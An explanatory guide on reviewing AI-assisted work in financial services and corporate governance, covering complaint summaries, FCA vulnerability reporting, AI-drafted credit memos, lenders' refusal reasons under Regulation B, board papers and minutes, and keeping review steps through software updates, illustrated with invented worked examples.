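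The ombudsman expects 228,600 new complaints this financial year, 15% more than it budgeted for, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. It names consumers' use of AI and the cost of living as likely contributors but gives no separate figure for either. Firms were also receiving long complaints with invented content, though the ombudsman understood in February 2026 that these were not yet causing significant operational problems.

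An AI-written complaint is still a complaint, as National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* stresses, so a firm has to handle it like any other. Mondaq's *When Members Use AI* advises pension trustees to work out which issues are really in dispute, check every legal reference and answer each substantive point once, however often the letter repeats it. A firm's own AI tool could help by grouping repeated points and listing the citations to check.

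When a firm uses AI to summarise a long AI-written complaint, the handler reads an account that has been rewritten twice. The customer's tool may have put the important fact deep in the letter, and the firm's tool may then omit it as a minor detail. Calling the customer to ask what happened could save the handler a lot of reading. The ombudsman also says that customers' recollections are best heard in their "authentic voice". Handlers should not dismiss a whole letter because it cites an invented court case, since the firm may still have charged the customer by mistake.

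### What the new reporting and redress rules change

From 2027, some of these AI labels will feed directly into a new complaints return, which the FCA will use to monitor how firms treat vulnerable customers. The first return covers 1 January to 30 June 2027. One measure counts every complaint from a customer whom the firm has identified as vulnerable, including through signs inferred by a system, even if the vulnerability is unrelated to the complaint. The other counts complaints about, or caused by, the firm's failure to consider or respond to a vulnerability. In the FCA's examples, a complaint from a customer with a hearing impairment who finds a website hard to navigate counts only under the first measure, while a complaint from a customer with early-stage dementia that the firm used overly complex language counts under both.

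A firm whose tool misses vulnerable customers will report fewer of them, so a low figure may reflect poor detection. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation raised a similar concern, noting that some firms use software to infer vulnerability and others do not. To check its figure, a firm can compare the customers its tool flagged with those its handlers identified after reading the file. The second measure depends even more on the handler, who must judge whether the firm failed the customer.

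Firms also report each complaint under its main cause. For banking products the categories include "Price, Sums, Fees and Charges" and "Financial Difficulties". A tool would probably put the £180 overdraft complaint in the first because the letter is about fees, but someone who had read the record of the call about the lost job would probably choose the second. If a bank misfiles hundreds of cases this way, its managers and the FCA will mistake a failure to help people in financial difficulty for a dispute about prices. The handler should therefore confirm the category after deciding the case.

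The other set of changes comes from the FCA's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), a joint paper with the ombudsman. The ombudsman plans a registration stage, at which it will check that a complaint is ready to investigate before giving it to a caseworker. When key information arrives late, a first assessment takes over three weeks longer on average. A customer who says a credit card was unaffordable, for instance, might have to provide bank statements or a credit file at the start. The ombudsman confirmed the plan on 11 August 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Pilots were due to begin in October with fraud and scam cases, but the rules are not expected before April 2027, according to Mondaq's *FOS Confirms Next Phase Of Redress System Reforms*.

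Firms will need the underlying documents ready sooner, and an AI summary will not replace them. In *Pre-registration and registration stages to go ahead, but no rules yet*, Addleshaw Goddard also advises firms to prepare for the ombudsman to return some complaints for further work. A firm will make better use of this second chance to find what the summary left out if a different handler starts from the original documents.

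Since 1 October 2026 the ombudsman has also had new powers to dismiss complaints, including where the customer has suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. If an AI summary mentions no distress, someone should listen to the calls before the firm argues for dismissal on that basis.

The FCA has also finalised guidance on when firms should report emerging problems to it. One consideration is whether the problem is likely to affect vulnerable customers. A classifier that has labelled vulnerable customers' complaints as queries for months could well be such a problem, so whoever finds the fault needs to tell the compliance team as well as the tool's supplier.

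### A bereavement missing from the summary

The following complaint file is invented. A customer repays a personal loan at £210 a month, due on the first of the month. On 8 July 2026 the bank receives a letter from her saying that a phone company has refused her a contract because her credit file shows missed payments. She wants the bank to refund £75 in late-payment charges. "I rang you in March and was told it would be sorted," she writes.

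According to the AI summary, the customer's direct debit failed in March, April and May, and the bank charged £25 each time, as the agreement allows. She phoned on 3 March about changing her payment account, and the bank changed it on 11 May. Later payments arrived on time. The tool finds no bank error and no sign of vulnerability. It recommends rejecting the complaint and drafts a polite letter reminding her to keep her payment details up to date.

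A hurried reviewer opens the loan account and finds three missed payments and three charges. He checks that the agreement permits the charges, and even reads the adviser's note of the March call: "Wants to change DD account, form to be sent." Everything in the summary is correct, and he approves the rejection after five minutes.

A more careful reviewer starts with the letter, in which the customer says that someone made her a promise. Neither the summary nor the note deals with that, so the reviewer opens the transcript. Nine minutes into the call, the customer explains that the payments came from her husband's account, which his bank froze after he died in February. The adviser promises to send a form and says the bank won't charge her while she waits for it. The bank never sent the form. The adviser's note left out the death and the promise about charges, and the AI tool had summarised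 the note instead of the call.

The reviewer then opens the call of 11 May, which the system had logged as a payment query. The customer says, "I've already told someone my husband died, and you're still charging me." That was a complaint, so the eight weeks began on 11 May and ended on 6 July, two days before her letter arrived. The bank has missed its deadline, and she can go to the ombudsman without waiting for a reply.

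The reviewer upholds the complaint. The bank refunds the April and May charges (£50) and £9 of extra interest, all of which it could have prevented. The March charge arose two days before the customer phoned, so the bank had not yet made a mistake, but it refunds the £25 as goodwill. It adds £200 for distress, a figure that in a real case would depend on the ombudsman's approach to similar complaints. She still owes £630 in missed instalments, which the bank lets her repay over six months without further charges.

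| | Hurried review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Documents opened | Loan account, agreement, adviser's note | The same, plus the customer's letter and both transcripts |
| Time taken | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Date the complaint began | 8 July | 11 May |
| Cause | Customer's direct debit failed | Bank did not send the form or suspend charges |
| Outcome | Rejected | Upheld |
| Payment to the customer | None | £284 |
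| Credit file | Unchanged | Bank asks for the missed-payment markers to be removed |
| Vulnerability, if reported under the 2027 rules | Not counted | Counted under both measures |

The bank also has to find out whether the same thing has happened to other customers. It can search the transcripts of calls logged as payment queries for words such as "died" and "funeral", then check what the advisers promised and whether the bank did it. Where a problem recurs, the FCA expects firms to consider contacting customers who may have lost out but have not complained. A recently bereaved customer may well have paid the charges without complaining. The bank should also give the tool the call transcripts, because a summary based only on advisers' notes could leave out another death.

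## Reviewing AI-drafted credit memos

Unlike a complaint reviewer, who works out what has already happened, a credit reviewer has to judge whether a borrower will repay over several years. No document in the file can settle that, but the accounts, bank statements and contracts limit what the reviewer can reasonably believe, so much of the review is comparing the memo with them.

### What a memo contains and who works on it

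A memo on a business loan usually starts with who wants to borrow, how much, for what purpose and for how long. It then describes the company, its owners and its market, analyses past accounts and forecasts, and identifies where the repayments will come from. Later parts cover the security, any guarantees, the covenants (promises the borrower makes for the life of the loan, such as keeping a ratio above a set level), the bank's policy limits, the risk rating and the main risks. The recommendation and proposed terms normally come last.

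AI tools can draft much of a credit memo. McKinsey's *Embracing generative AI in credit risk*, which draws on an early survey of 24 institutions, describes tools that extract information, analyse the financials, produce charts and write sections of the memo from preset instructions. Portfolio managers then review the draft and the tool's estimate of its own confidence. That estimate may help with a blurred figure in a scanned page, but it is less useful when the tool has copied a figure correctly and misunderstood what it means.

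The relationship manager supplies facts that the accounts don't contain, such as why the founder wants to retire, and usually wants the loan to go ahead. The analyst compares the manager's description of the business with the documents and takes responsibility for the analysis, even if a tool wrote most of the memo. A credit officer decides on loans up to a personal limit, and a committee decides on the larger or more unusual ones. Neither has time to redo the analysis, so both depend on the analyst having done it.

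Under the EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, quoted in the Open Risk Manual's *Objectivity and impartiality in credit decision-making*, EU banks should have controls that keep credit decisions objective and deal with conflicts of interest. This is another reason why the relationship manager who prompted the memo should not be its only reviewer.

Independent loan review takes place after the bank has approved the loan. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems* sets out how US regulators expect it to work. The reviewers have no control over the loan and no ties to the people who approved it. They typically review significant loans once a year or on renewal, checking the sources of repayment, the assumptions, the paperwork and the approvals. Where a bank uses automated underwriting, they also look at how staff override it. If they rate a loan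 lower than the lending staff did, the lower rating usually stands unless someone persuades them with new information.

The guidance lets loan reviewers use other teams' information as long as they evaluate it critically and make their own assessment. With AI-drafted memos, this means reviewers start from the borrower's documents, not from the memo or a new summary by the same tool. Loan review happens after the bank has paid out, so it can limit a loss and expose a weak process, but it can't replace a check before approval.

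### Company memos and consumer scores

A credit memo is a written argument about one borrower, and a reader can disagree with any paragraph of it. A consumer credit score, by contrast, comes from a model that uses the same kinds of facts about every applicant. The lender compares each score with a cut-off and may decide thousands of applications a day this way.

Company credit memos and consumer credit scores need different kinds of review. For a memo, someone has to go through the company's file. For scores, people are most useful when they build and test the model, set the cut-off and decide the applications close to it. The law differs too, since the SCHUFA judgment and the AI Act's rules on credit scoring protect individuals. A bank that treats both as "credit AI" may end up checking only a 5% sample of its company memos, or having a clerk look at every consumer score for thirty seconds.

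### The checks, in order

The order matters because each check uses the results of earlier ones. For example, a covenant test is unreliable if the earnings it uses are wrong.

| Check | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Figures against the accounts | Match each number to a page and redo the sums | Whether these are the right accounts |
| Adjustments to earnings | List unusual items and large changes between years | Whether each item is likely to recur |
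| Covenant and policy tests | Calculate each ratio and compare it with the limit | Whether the bank should make an exception |
| Omitted risks | List documents and notes that the draft does not cite | Which omissions could prevent repayment |
| Sources for market claims | Open the source and show its date | Whether it is independent and fits this borrower |
| Recommendation | Flag any conflict with a failed test | Whether the loan makes sense on these facts |

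Software is better than people at matching 200 figures to their sources, because people get bored. The analyst's time is better spent checking whether the accounts are the right ones. They may belong to the parent company or be unaudited drafts. If the company changed its year-end and the accounts cover 15 months, annual earnings will look about a quarter too high even though every figure matches its source.

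Adjusting earnings takes more experience. To estimate what the business earns in a normal year, lenders remove income and costs that are unlikely to recur. An owner may ask the bank to ignore a £60,000 legal bill as exceptional. If the company has had a similar bill in each of the last three years, the analyst should count it as a cost. A tool can find all three bills, but someone who knows the trade has to decide whether they are a normal cost of the business.

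Ordinary software with a fixed formula should calculate the covenant and policy ratios, since a language model would only add another source of error. The analyst confirms that the formula uses the definitions in the loan agreement or the bank's policy. These can differ, for example in whether they deduct tax from earnings.

Before reading the draft's list of risks, the analyst can list what might stop the borrower repaying. For the joinery company, that might be a lost customer, a rise in timber prices or the owner falling ill. She then compares the two lists and looks for evidence on any risk the draft has left out.

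Checking market claims takes less expertise but some persistence. A sentence such as "demand for bespoke joinery is growing by 6% a year" may come from a trade body that benefits from optimistic figures or from a report on another country, or it may have no source. If nobody can find the source, the analyst should delete the sentence and check whether the forecast relied on it.

The last check is whether the recommendation follows from the rest of the memo. A credit officer can check this by reading the risks and deciding what terms they call for before reading the recommendation. If the main risk is a contract that ends in the spring, sensible terms might require the company to renew it before the bank releases any money. A recommendation to lend on standard terms would then need an explanation.

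### How a £90,000 grant gets to committee

Suppose the joinery company earns £1.20m in a normal year, before interest, tax and depreciation. With the new £400,000 loan, it would owe £1.00m a year in interest and repayments on all its debts. Debt-service cover is earnings divided by these payments, and the bank's policy requires at least 1.25 times.

True cover: £1.20m ÷ £1.00m = 1.20

Cover in the draft: (£1.20m + £0.09m) ÷ £1.00m = 1.29

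The extra £90,000 is a one-off grant from the local council for keeping the workshop in the town. The accounts include it under other income, with an explanation in a note. The AI tool counts it as normal earnings, and the draft describes cover of 1.29 times as "comfortably above policy".

The figure passes the first check because it matches the accounts to the pound and the draft links to the right page. The arithmetic is correct, and the policy software compares 1.29 with 1.25 and shows a pass. If the analyst stops there, the committee receives a memo in which every number has a source and every test is marked as passed, so members have little reason to ask about other income.

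The earnings check stops the error. The analyst compares other income over three years, finds nothing in the first two and £90,000 in the third, and opens the note. Software could have flagged the jump, but some grants come every year, so somebody has to read the terms of this one to see whether it will recur. She removes the grant from earnings and reruns the policy test, which the loan fails.

The bank can still lend. Cover would reach 1.25 if annual payments fell by £40,000. The new £400,000 loan would cost the company about £100,000 a year over five years at 8%. Lending £240,000 instead, or spreading the full amount over ten years, would reduce that to about £60,000, though the longer term makes sense only if the machines will last that long. The committee could also accept 1.20 as an exception to policy, but it should do so knowingly and record why.

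If nobody catches the mistake, it may also affect the covenant. Suppose the bank requires the company to keep cover of at least 1.20. On the draft's figures, earnings could fall by £90,000 before cover reached that level. In fact cover is already at 1.20, so a slightly worse year would put the company in breach.

The memo has a bigger problem than the grant, because it still omits the housebuilder's expiring contract, which provides 60% of sales. If the company lost the contract and replaced two-thirds of the work, its sales would fall by 20%. Even if earnings fell by only the same percentage, they would drop to £960,000, less than the company owes. They would probably fall further, because rent and many wages would stay the same. An analyst who finds the grant, corrects the ratio and stops there would still send the committee a misleading memo.

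### Finding out whether anyone has an opinion

Writing a memo by hand forces the writer to make some decisions about the borrower, unless they copy last year's memo. A language model can supply those decisions along with the prose. It might write, "While customer concentration is a consideration, the company's long-standing relationships support the proposal." This looks like a judgement, but the relationship manager and the analyst may not have decided whether the relationships are good enough to lend against. The manager may assume that the analyst made the judgement, while the analyst assumes it reflects what the manager knows about the customer.

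Some features of these tools can make this harder to notice. S&P Global's *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026), a case study of its own memo-writing product, describes a display of the AI's chain of thought, covering the data, the analyst's input and the reasons for the final answer. That may help someone trace a conclusion, but generated reasons don't show that an analyst agrees with them. The product can also refresh a memo "with a click". The new figures may be useful, but last year's opinion could stay in the memo without anyone reconsidering it.

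The approver can find out by talking to the analyst for five minutes without the memo on the screen. Useful questions include what has to go right for the bank to get its money back, what she changed in the draft, and what would make her recommend refusal. For the joinery company, a good answer would mention the housebuilder almost at once. Someone who has only edited the draft tends to repeat its phrases about experienced management and a strong order book.

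It also helps to ask whether a different fact would change the recommendation, because a recommendation that no fact could change probably wasn't based on the facts. For example, the credit officer might ask whether the analyst would still lend if the housebuilder had already decided not to renew. If she would, she should be able to say where the repayments would come from.

This method is limited because a confident person can improvise an opinion on the spot, and a nervous junior who has thought carefully may answer badly. If the analyst recorded a view before seeing the draft, the bank could instead put that view at the top of the memo. The committee would then know whose opinion it was reading and could compare it with the recommendation below.

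### Time savings and human inconsistency

Vendors sell these tools mainly on speed. An S&P Global case study reports that a team at an unnamed bank "saw the ability to save hours of time" and that the product minimises the need to check information manually. S&P Global sells the product and gives no measurements, so these claims are unverified. Less manual checking is also a questionable selling point for a document whose errors may cost £400,000.

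McKinsey gives firmer numbers, but for climate-risk questionnaires rather than credit memos. Banks cut the time to answer the questions from more than two hours to less than 15 minutes, and 90% of the answers were fully correct. That success rate would be poor for a memo, because if a memo relied on 20 such answers and the errors were independent, the chance that all were fully correct would be about 12%.

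To work out how much time the tool saves, a bank should time the whole process from receiving the documents to making the decision, including any rework on drafts that the credit officer sends back. If the tool saves six hours of writing but a proper review takes two hours longer, the bank saves four hours.

Analysts who draft memos without AI make mistakes too. In *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting*, Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2024) argue that lenders should audit the consistency of their underwriters before investing millions in AI. They worry that a lender can end up automating its own inconsistency, because developers train and test models on past decisions. In a case study of a specialist lender, they developed a method that estimates how strongly the evidence in a loan application, some of it conflicting, supports each possible decision,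 and compared these estimates with underwriters' judgements.

This is a good reason to examine human decisions, but a case study of one specialist lender can't show how often underwriters elsewhere disagree. An underwriter who disagreed with the estimate wasn't necessarily wrong either, since he may have known something missing from the data.

A bank can measure how much its credit officers disagree by giving ten of them the same file and asking each to decide alone. If seven approve the loan and three refuse it, two officers chosen at random will disagree 47% of the time, so the borrower's chances depend heavily on who handles the file. The bank can then repeat the exercise with similar files accompanied by AI drafts. Closer agreement would be an improvement only if the decisions were also sound, because a draft that misstates cover as 1.29 times could lead all ten officers to the same wrong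 decision.

### The reasons a US lender must give

When a lender refuses a consumer credit, the reviewer also checks the explanation. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give applicants the specific, principal reasons for a refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. The lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the wording quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff, citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

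The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on these rules. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The source of the reasons therefore depends on how the lender made the decision.

| How the lender refused the application | Where the reasons must come from |
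|---|---|
| The score was too low | Factors the system actually scored |
| A person decided without a score | Factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed |
| The applicant passed the score, then a person refused | Factors the person reviewed, even if the system had also scored them |
| The score fell in a grey band, then a person refused | Both the scoring and the person's assessment |
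| One fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggered automatic refusal | That fact |

The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would find it odd. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

A reviewer who writes the refusal letter afterwards can easily break this rule while trying to be helpful. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because she has moved house recently. The reviewer opens her file, notices large credit card balances and gives those as the reason. The letter sounds sensible, but the balances are not why the lender refused her. She may spend a year paying off the cards, apply again and get the same answer. If the lender had the wrong date for her move, she has also lost the chance to correct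 it.

An AI tool that drafts refusal letters can make the same mistake faster, because it is good at writing reasons that fit a file. It should work only from the factors stored at the time of the decision. When a person makes the decision, they should write down their reasons before the tool drafts the letter, as with complaint letters. If a lender cannot establish which factors led its model to refuse someone, a reviewer can't fix that by guessing. The lender needs a model it can explain, or a person who makes a fresh decision and gives the reasons for it.

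Regulation B also covers business credit, with notice rules that vary by the applicant's revenue. If an American bank refused a company like the joinery and gave reasons, the owner would learn very little from "does not meet our cover policy". She could act on a more specific reason, such as "cash flow is too low for the proposed loan payments".

### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to AI. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that a lender must still give reasons when it uses a complex algorithm. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concluded that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample forms if it is not the true one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

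The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, and they remain on its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) covered 67 documents and gave general reasons that had little to do with AI. The CFPB wanted to issue guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promised not to enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

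A lender that gives approximate reasons because the circulars were withdrawn is taking a risk. The circulars interpreted the law, and withdrawing them did not change the Act or Regulation B. The rule against ticking the closest reason comes from the regulation's own commentary, which Circular 2023-03 quoted. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026, but according to the National Consumer Law Center, the three major changes concern indirect discrimination, discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. None of them removes the duty to give reasons.

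Other regulators can also enforce the Act, and consumers' lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning in litigation (NCLC, 2025). Lenders should therefore cite Regulation B and its commentary as the source of the duty, and use the circulars only as a guide to how a court or another regulator might apply that duty to an algorithm.

### The Hamburg credit card fine

European data protection law leads to a similar result. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine on a financial company it did not name. According to the authority's own statement, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), the company's algorithms had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, without human involvement. When the customers asked why, the company did not adequately meet its legal duties to inform them.

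According to the announcement, the authority penalised the company for how it answered its customers, not for using automation. The authority reduced the fine substantially because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process, and the company accepted the penalty. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023 over another unexplained card refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*.

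Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons clearly. A lender can test this by picking ten card applications it refused last month and asking staff to explain each refusal to the applicant, using only what the system stored when it made the decision.

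## Reviewing AI-assisted board and committee papers

A board decides as a group, using papers that managers write about work most directors never see. The insurer's directors have probably never visited the supplier that may take over their claims. They depend on the operations director to send them the right facts, and some of them may read only the two-page summary. A credit committee is in a similar position when it relies on an analyst's memo.

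Several readers can make up for this dependence, but only if they read the underlying material. Suppose eight directors each read the full due-diligence report, and each has a 20% chance of noticing that the paper omits the condition about the supplier's claims system. If they read independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 83%. If only two read the report, it falls to 36%. If all eight read only the summary, they have nothing to compare it with.

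### The duty to read

The leading judgment on how much a director must read is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case after the property group involved. In September 2007 Centro's directors approved annual accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term liabilities as long-term and omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the year-end. A sister group's accounts misclassified another A$500 million.

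The judge called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious. He also assumed that their finance chief and auditors, who had not warned them, were competent. He still found that the directors had breached their duties. Each director had to read and understand the accounts, compare them with what he knew about the company and ask about anything that did not fit. On the day they approved the accounts, the directors extended one of the sister group's loans to 31 March 2008, less than seven months away.

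The directors argued that they had too much to read. Some of the evidence about the sister group's debt was on two pages of a board pack of more than 1,180 pages. Neither the executive summary of the business plan nor management's presentation had mentioned it. The judge pointed to other papers that showed the debt, and said that a board can control the information it receives. He ruled that the volume of material did not excuse a failure to read the accounts, though he allowed that it might excuse a failure to read less significant documents.

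The judgment concerned accounts that the law requires directors to approve, so it does not oblige the insurer's directors to read every annex to an outsourcing proposal. It also lets directors delegate the drafting. It does not bind UK courts, but the UK's Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment, which is hard when they have not understood a proposal.

In March 2026 the same court decided *ASIC v Bekier*, which concerned money-laundering risks at the casino operator Star Entertainment. It found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had failed to bring serious problems to the board, but cleared the seven non-executive directors, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). The court later ordered the chief executive to pay A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing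 companies for six years. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* reports that he intended to appeal. Managers who fail to bring serious problems to the board can therefore be personally liable, even if the directors are not.

The judge, Michael Lee, discussed AI because some directors had pleaded information overload. Fasken's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) points out that AI was not central to the findings. His comments are the first by an Australian court on directors' use of AI, and most of the recent guidance draws on them.

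### When management drafts the paper

The paper's sponsor must vouch for it, however much of it an AI tool wrote. Bell (2026), in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a legal reason. Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on information from an employee or expert was reasonable if the director reasonably believed that person to be competent, assessed the information independently and relied on it in good faith. Bell reads this as excluding AI tools, which are neither employees nor experts. He adds that the director's belief may need to cover the employee's competence in using AI. Bell is the Chief Justice of New South Wales, but he gave these views in a lecture, so they are not a ruling.

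The most likely fault in the insurer's paper is a softened warning. Suppose the consultants wrote in their report, "We recommend this supplier only if it replaces its claims system before any work moves." In the AI draft this becomes, "The supplier plans to modernise its claims system during the transition." Both sentences may be true, but the second replaces the consultants' condition with the supplier's plan. A reviewer who checked only whether the paper mentions the claims system would miss the change.

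The reviewer can look for this fault by searching the report for phrases such as "only if", "unless", "subject to" and "we could not verify", then comparing each passage with the draft. Figures should be compared too. If the draft promises savings of £1.8 million a year, the reviewer should check whether the consultants expected them from the first year or only from the third. Managers softened warnings long before they had AI, particularly when they had already promised the savings. AI makes this easier because nobody has to choose the milder wording, and a team that likes the result may leave it alone.

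Invented sources are easier to find if someone checks for them. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report was a review of a system for penalising jobseekers who missed their obligations, not a board paper. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed that it cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that its team had used a generative AI tool.

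The government department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Even if so, a reader who finds an invented source has good reason to wonder what else nobody checked. Opening every reference before delivery would have exposed the missing research. For a board paper with 12 outside sources, this takes an hour at five minutes each. As with a call transcript, the reviewer should open the document itself instead of asking the tool about it.

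### When directors summarise the pack

Directors' use of AI is still uneven. Bell cites a 2025 PwC survey of 638 US directors in which 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into oversight. He also reports that Lloyds Banking Group announced a specialist boardroom tool in April 2026, mainly to help executives prepare for meetings. In Australia, adoption often comes from individual directors experimenting informally, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' guide *AI use by directors and boards* (2026).

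A director who summarises the pack for personal use is the only person who can vouch for the summary, because the operations director approved the two-page paper but has never seen the five-line version the director's tool made from it. If each round of shortening keeps nine in ten of the important warnings, a director who reads a summary of a summary misses about one in five.

The AICD tells directors not to substitute AI summaries for reading and questioning the papers. *AI in the boardroom* (2026), from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, reports that Justice Lee took the same view, although he found "nothing objectionable" in using AI tools to help with board materials. A director can therefore use a summary to decide what to read first, but should read the full paper before voting. If the summary doesn't match the paper, the director should tell the paper's owner, since other directors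 may have received the same wrong summary.

Directors also create risks by choosing their own AI tools. Valeska Bloch, a technology partner at the law firm Allens, says in AICD's *Using AI on board papers* that the mistake she sees most often is "shadow use", in which directors put board papers into unauthorised tools. This can expose confidential information and waive legal privilege, which lets a company withhold its legal advice from an opponent. Mallesons' *All above board* advises boards to prohibit open AI platforms for reviewing papers and preparing minutes.

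Banning public AI tools may not be enough, because directors who face a thousand pages and have no approved tool will be tempted to use the one on their phone, as Bell also warns. It is probably better to provide a secure tool as well, which should normally search only the papers management has sent to the board. If it can search all the company's files, a director may start investigating operational matters without management's knowledge. The AICD lists the absence of such limits as a warning sign.

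### Whether very long packs justify AI summaries

At two minutes a page, a pack of 1,180 pages takes 39 hours to read. Few non-executive directors have that much time before each meeting, so without AI many will skim. According to AICD's *AI and board reporting*, Justice Lee described directors who read what looks central, scan what seems material and assume that someone would have highlighted anything alarming. A fair test would compare an AI summary with this kind of reading, and the summary might well do better.

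The Centro papers suggest that directors would gain more by using AI to question a board pack than to shorten it, though nobody has tested an AI tool on those papers. The board regularly received a schedule showing that the group's borrowings had an average maturity of between 3 and 4.7 years. An expert witness thought this would suggest to a reader that short-term debt was not an immediate problem. An AI summary would quite possibly have kept that average. But if a director had asked the tool which loans fell due within a year and where the accounts showed them, it might have found the loan extended to March 2008.

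Some academics argue that directors may eventually have to use AI to be properly informed. Bell thinks that expecting a board to consult everything a tool could find is too prescriptive, and that directors should instead ask whether they have enough reliable information to make the decision. By that test, an AI summary is a reasonable way to find background in an old audit report, but a poor basis for approving accounts or an outsourcing contract.

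Summaries also don't fix the board pack itself. According to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), Justice Lee held that directors must receive information they can digest without an AI summary. Boards should therefore control the volume, quality and timing of their papers, as Shackell and Williams (2026) recommend in *When risk gets lost in the noise*. Cutting 1,180 pages to 300 would reduce the reading time to ten hours. If the board buys a summarising tool instead, managers have less reason to shorten the papers.

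### When AI drafts the minutes

Minutes record what the board decided and broadly why, and do not need to report everything each director said. AI tools can draft them from a transcript or notes. Company secretaries and general counsel in the US are evaluating this, but few have adopted it, according to Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026).

The chair and the company secretary, who organises the board's meetings and records, should both vouch for the draft minutes, because they were in the room and can tell whether a remark was a passing worry or a condition of someone's support. Suppose one of the insurer's directors says, "I'm against this unless the new claims system is working first," and the others agree to make that a condition. An AI draft might read, "The board discussed the timing of the transition and approved the proposal." Managers who rely on those minutes could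 sign the contract before the claims system is working.

The tool can also lose a dissent if the secretary tells it to omit names, as minutes often leave out who said what. That instruction could remove a director's vote against the proposal even when the director asked for it to be recorded. To prevent this, the secretary can write down each decision, condition, dissent and conflict of interest during the meeting, before seeing any AI draft, and then check the draft against those notes. A credit committee needs the same check, since a missing condition in its minutes could lead the bank to pay out the joinery company's loan before the housebuilder has renewed its contract.

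Lawyers disagree about whether AI should draft minutes at all. In Faegre Drinker's *Board Minutes Are Not a Job for AI* (2025), the corporate lawyer Doug Raymond argues against it mainly because the tools are not yet reliable enough. *Board minutes in the age of AI* (2025), from the AICD and the Governance Institute (a professional body for company secretaries and other governance staff), instead sets out safeguards for boards and company secretaries that choose to use the tools. The AICD treats minutes that no person has reviewed as a warning sign.

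Even accurate transcripts can do harm. Directors may speak less frankly if they know that a tool is recording them, and the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain the transcript, as Skadden (2026) warns. If the tool drafts the minutes from the secretary's notes instead, no recording is needed, but the tool can't recover anything the notes omit. For a contentious decision, the secretary may finish sooner by writing the minutes without AI, because there is less to check.

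### A procedure for the outsourcing paper

The insurer could handle its paper in five steps:

1. **Name an owner.** The operations director's name goes on the paper, and the director must be able to explain the recommendation to the board without the AI draft.
2. **Trace the content.** The reviewer from outside the project matches every figure, warning and outside source to the original document, and notes the page. If anyone edits the paper afterwards, the reviewer checks the changes.
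3. **Tell the board about the AI.** A line such as "AI-assisted" tells directors very little. A better note would read, "An AI tool condensed the due-diligence report and drafted the options. The head of procurement compared both with the full report." Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, want directors to be equally open about using AI to digest the papers.
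4. **Keep the full paper beside the summary.** The company secretary sends both, with the due-diligence report, at least a week before the meeting. The summary links to the pages that contain the consultants' conditions, so that a director can check them in a few minutes.
5. **Have those who attended approve the minutes.** The secretary circulates the draft within a few days, while people still remember the discussion. Directors who attended correct it, and the board approves it at the next meeting. Anyone who was absent cannot confirm what the others said.

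The second step takes the most time, perhaps a morning for a two-page paper based on a 90-page report. If the insurer can't spare a morning for every paper, it should start with those containing proposals for the board to approve.

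## Keeping the review step when tools are updated

The reviews described so far depend on software settings as well as on people. The complaint handler can open a call transcript because the system gives him access, and the letter waits for his decision because the system is set to hold it. A supplier or a colleague can change either setting in an afternoon, often while improving something else. Most firms have change control, a procedure for assessing, testing and approving system changes before they go live, but testers usually check whether the system still works. A complaints system that runs faster because it no longer waits for approval will pass that test.

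### Five ways an update can defeat a review

Sometimes an update removes the review step altogether. Suppose the bank moves its complaints to a new case-management system. The old system stopped anyone from closing a hardship case until a second handler had signed it. The migration team copies the box for the second signature but not the rule that it must be filled in, so the first handler can close the case with the box empty. A new default can have the same effect, for example if a supplier adds automatic sending of routine replies and switches it on for every client.

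In other cases the review step remains but happens too late. The bank might connect its credit memo tool to a service that sends documents for signature. If that service sends the joinery company a loan offer when the memo is "complete" instead of "approved", the credit officer is reviewing an offer the bank has already made. If the decision concerns an individual, late review also changes the legal position, because the ICO's draft guidance requires human involvement before the firm applies the decision.

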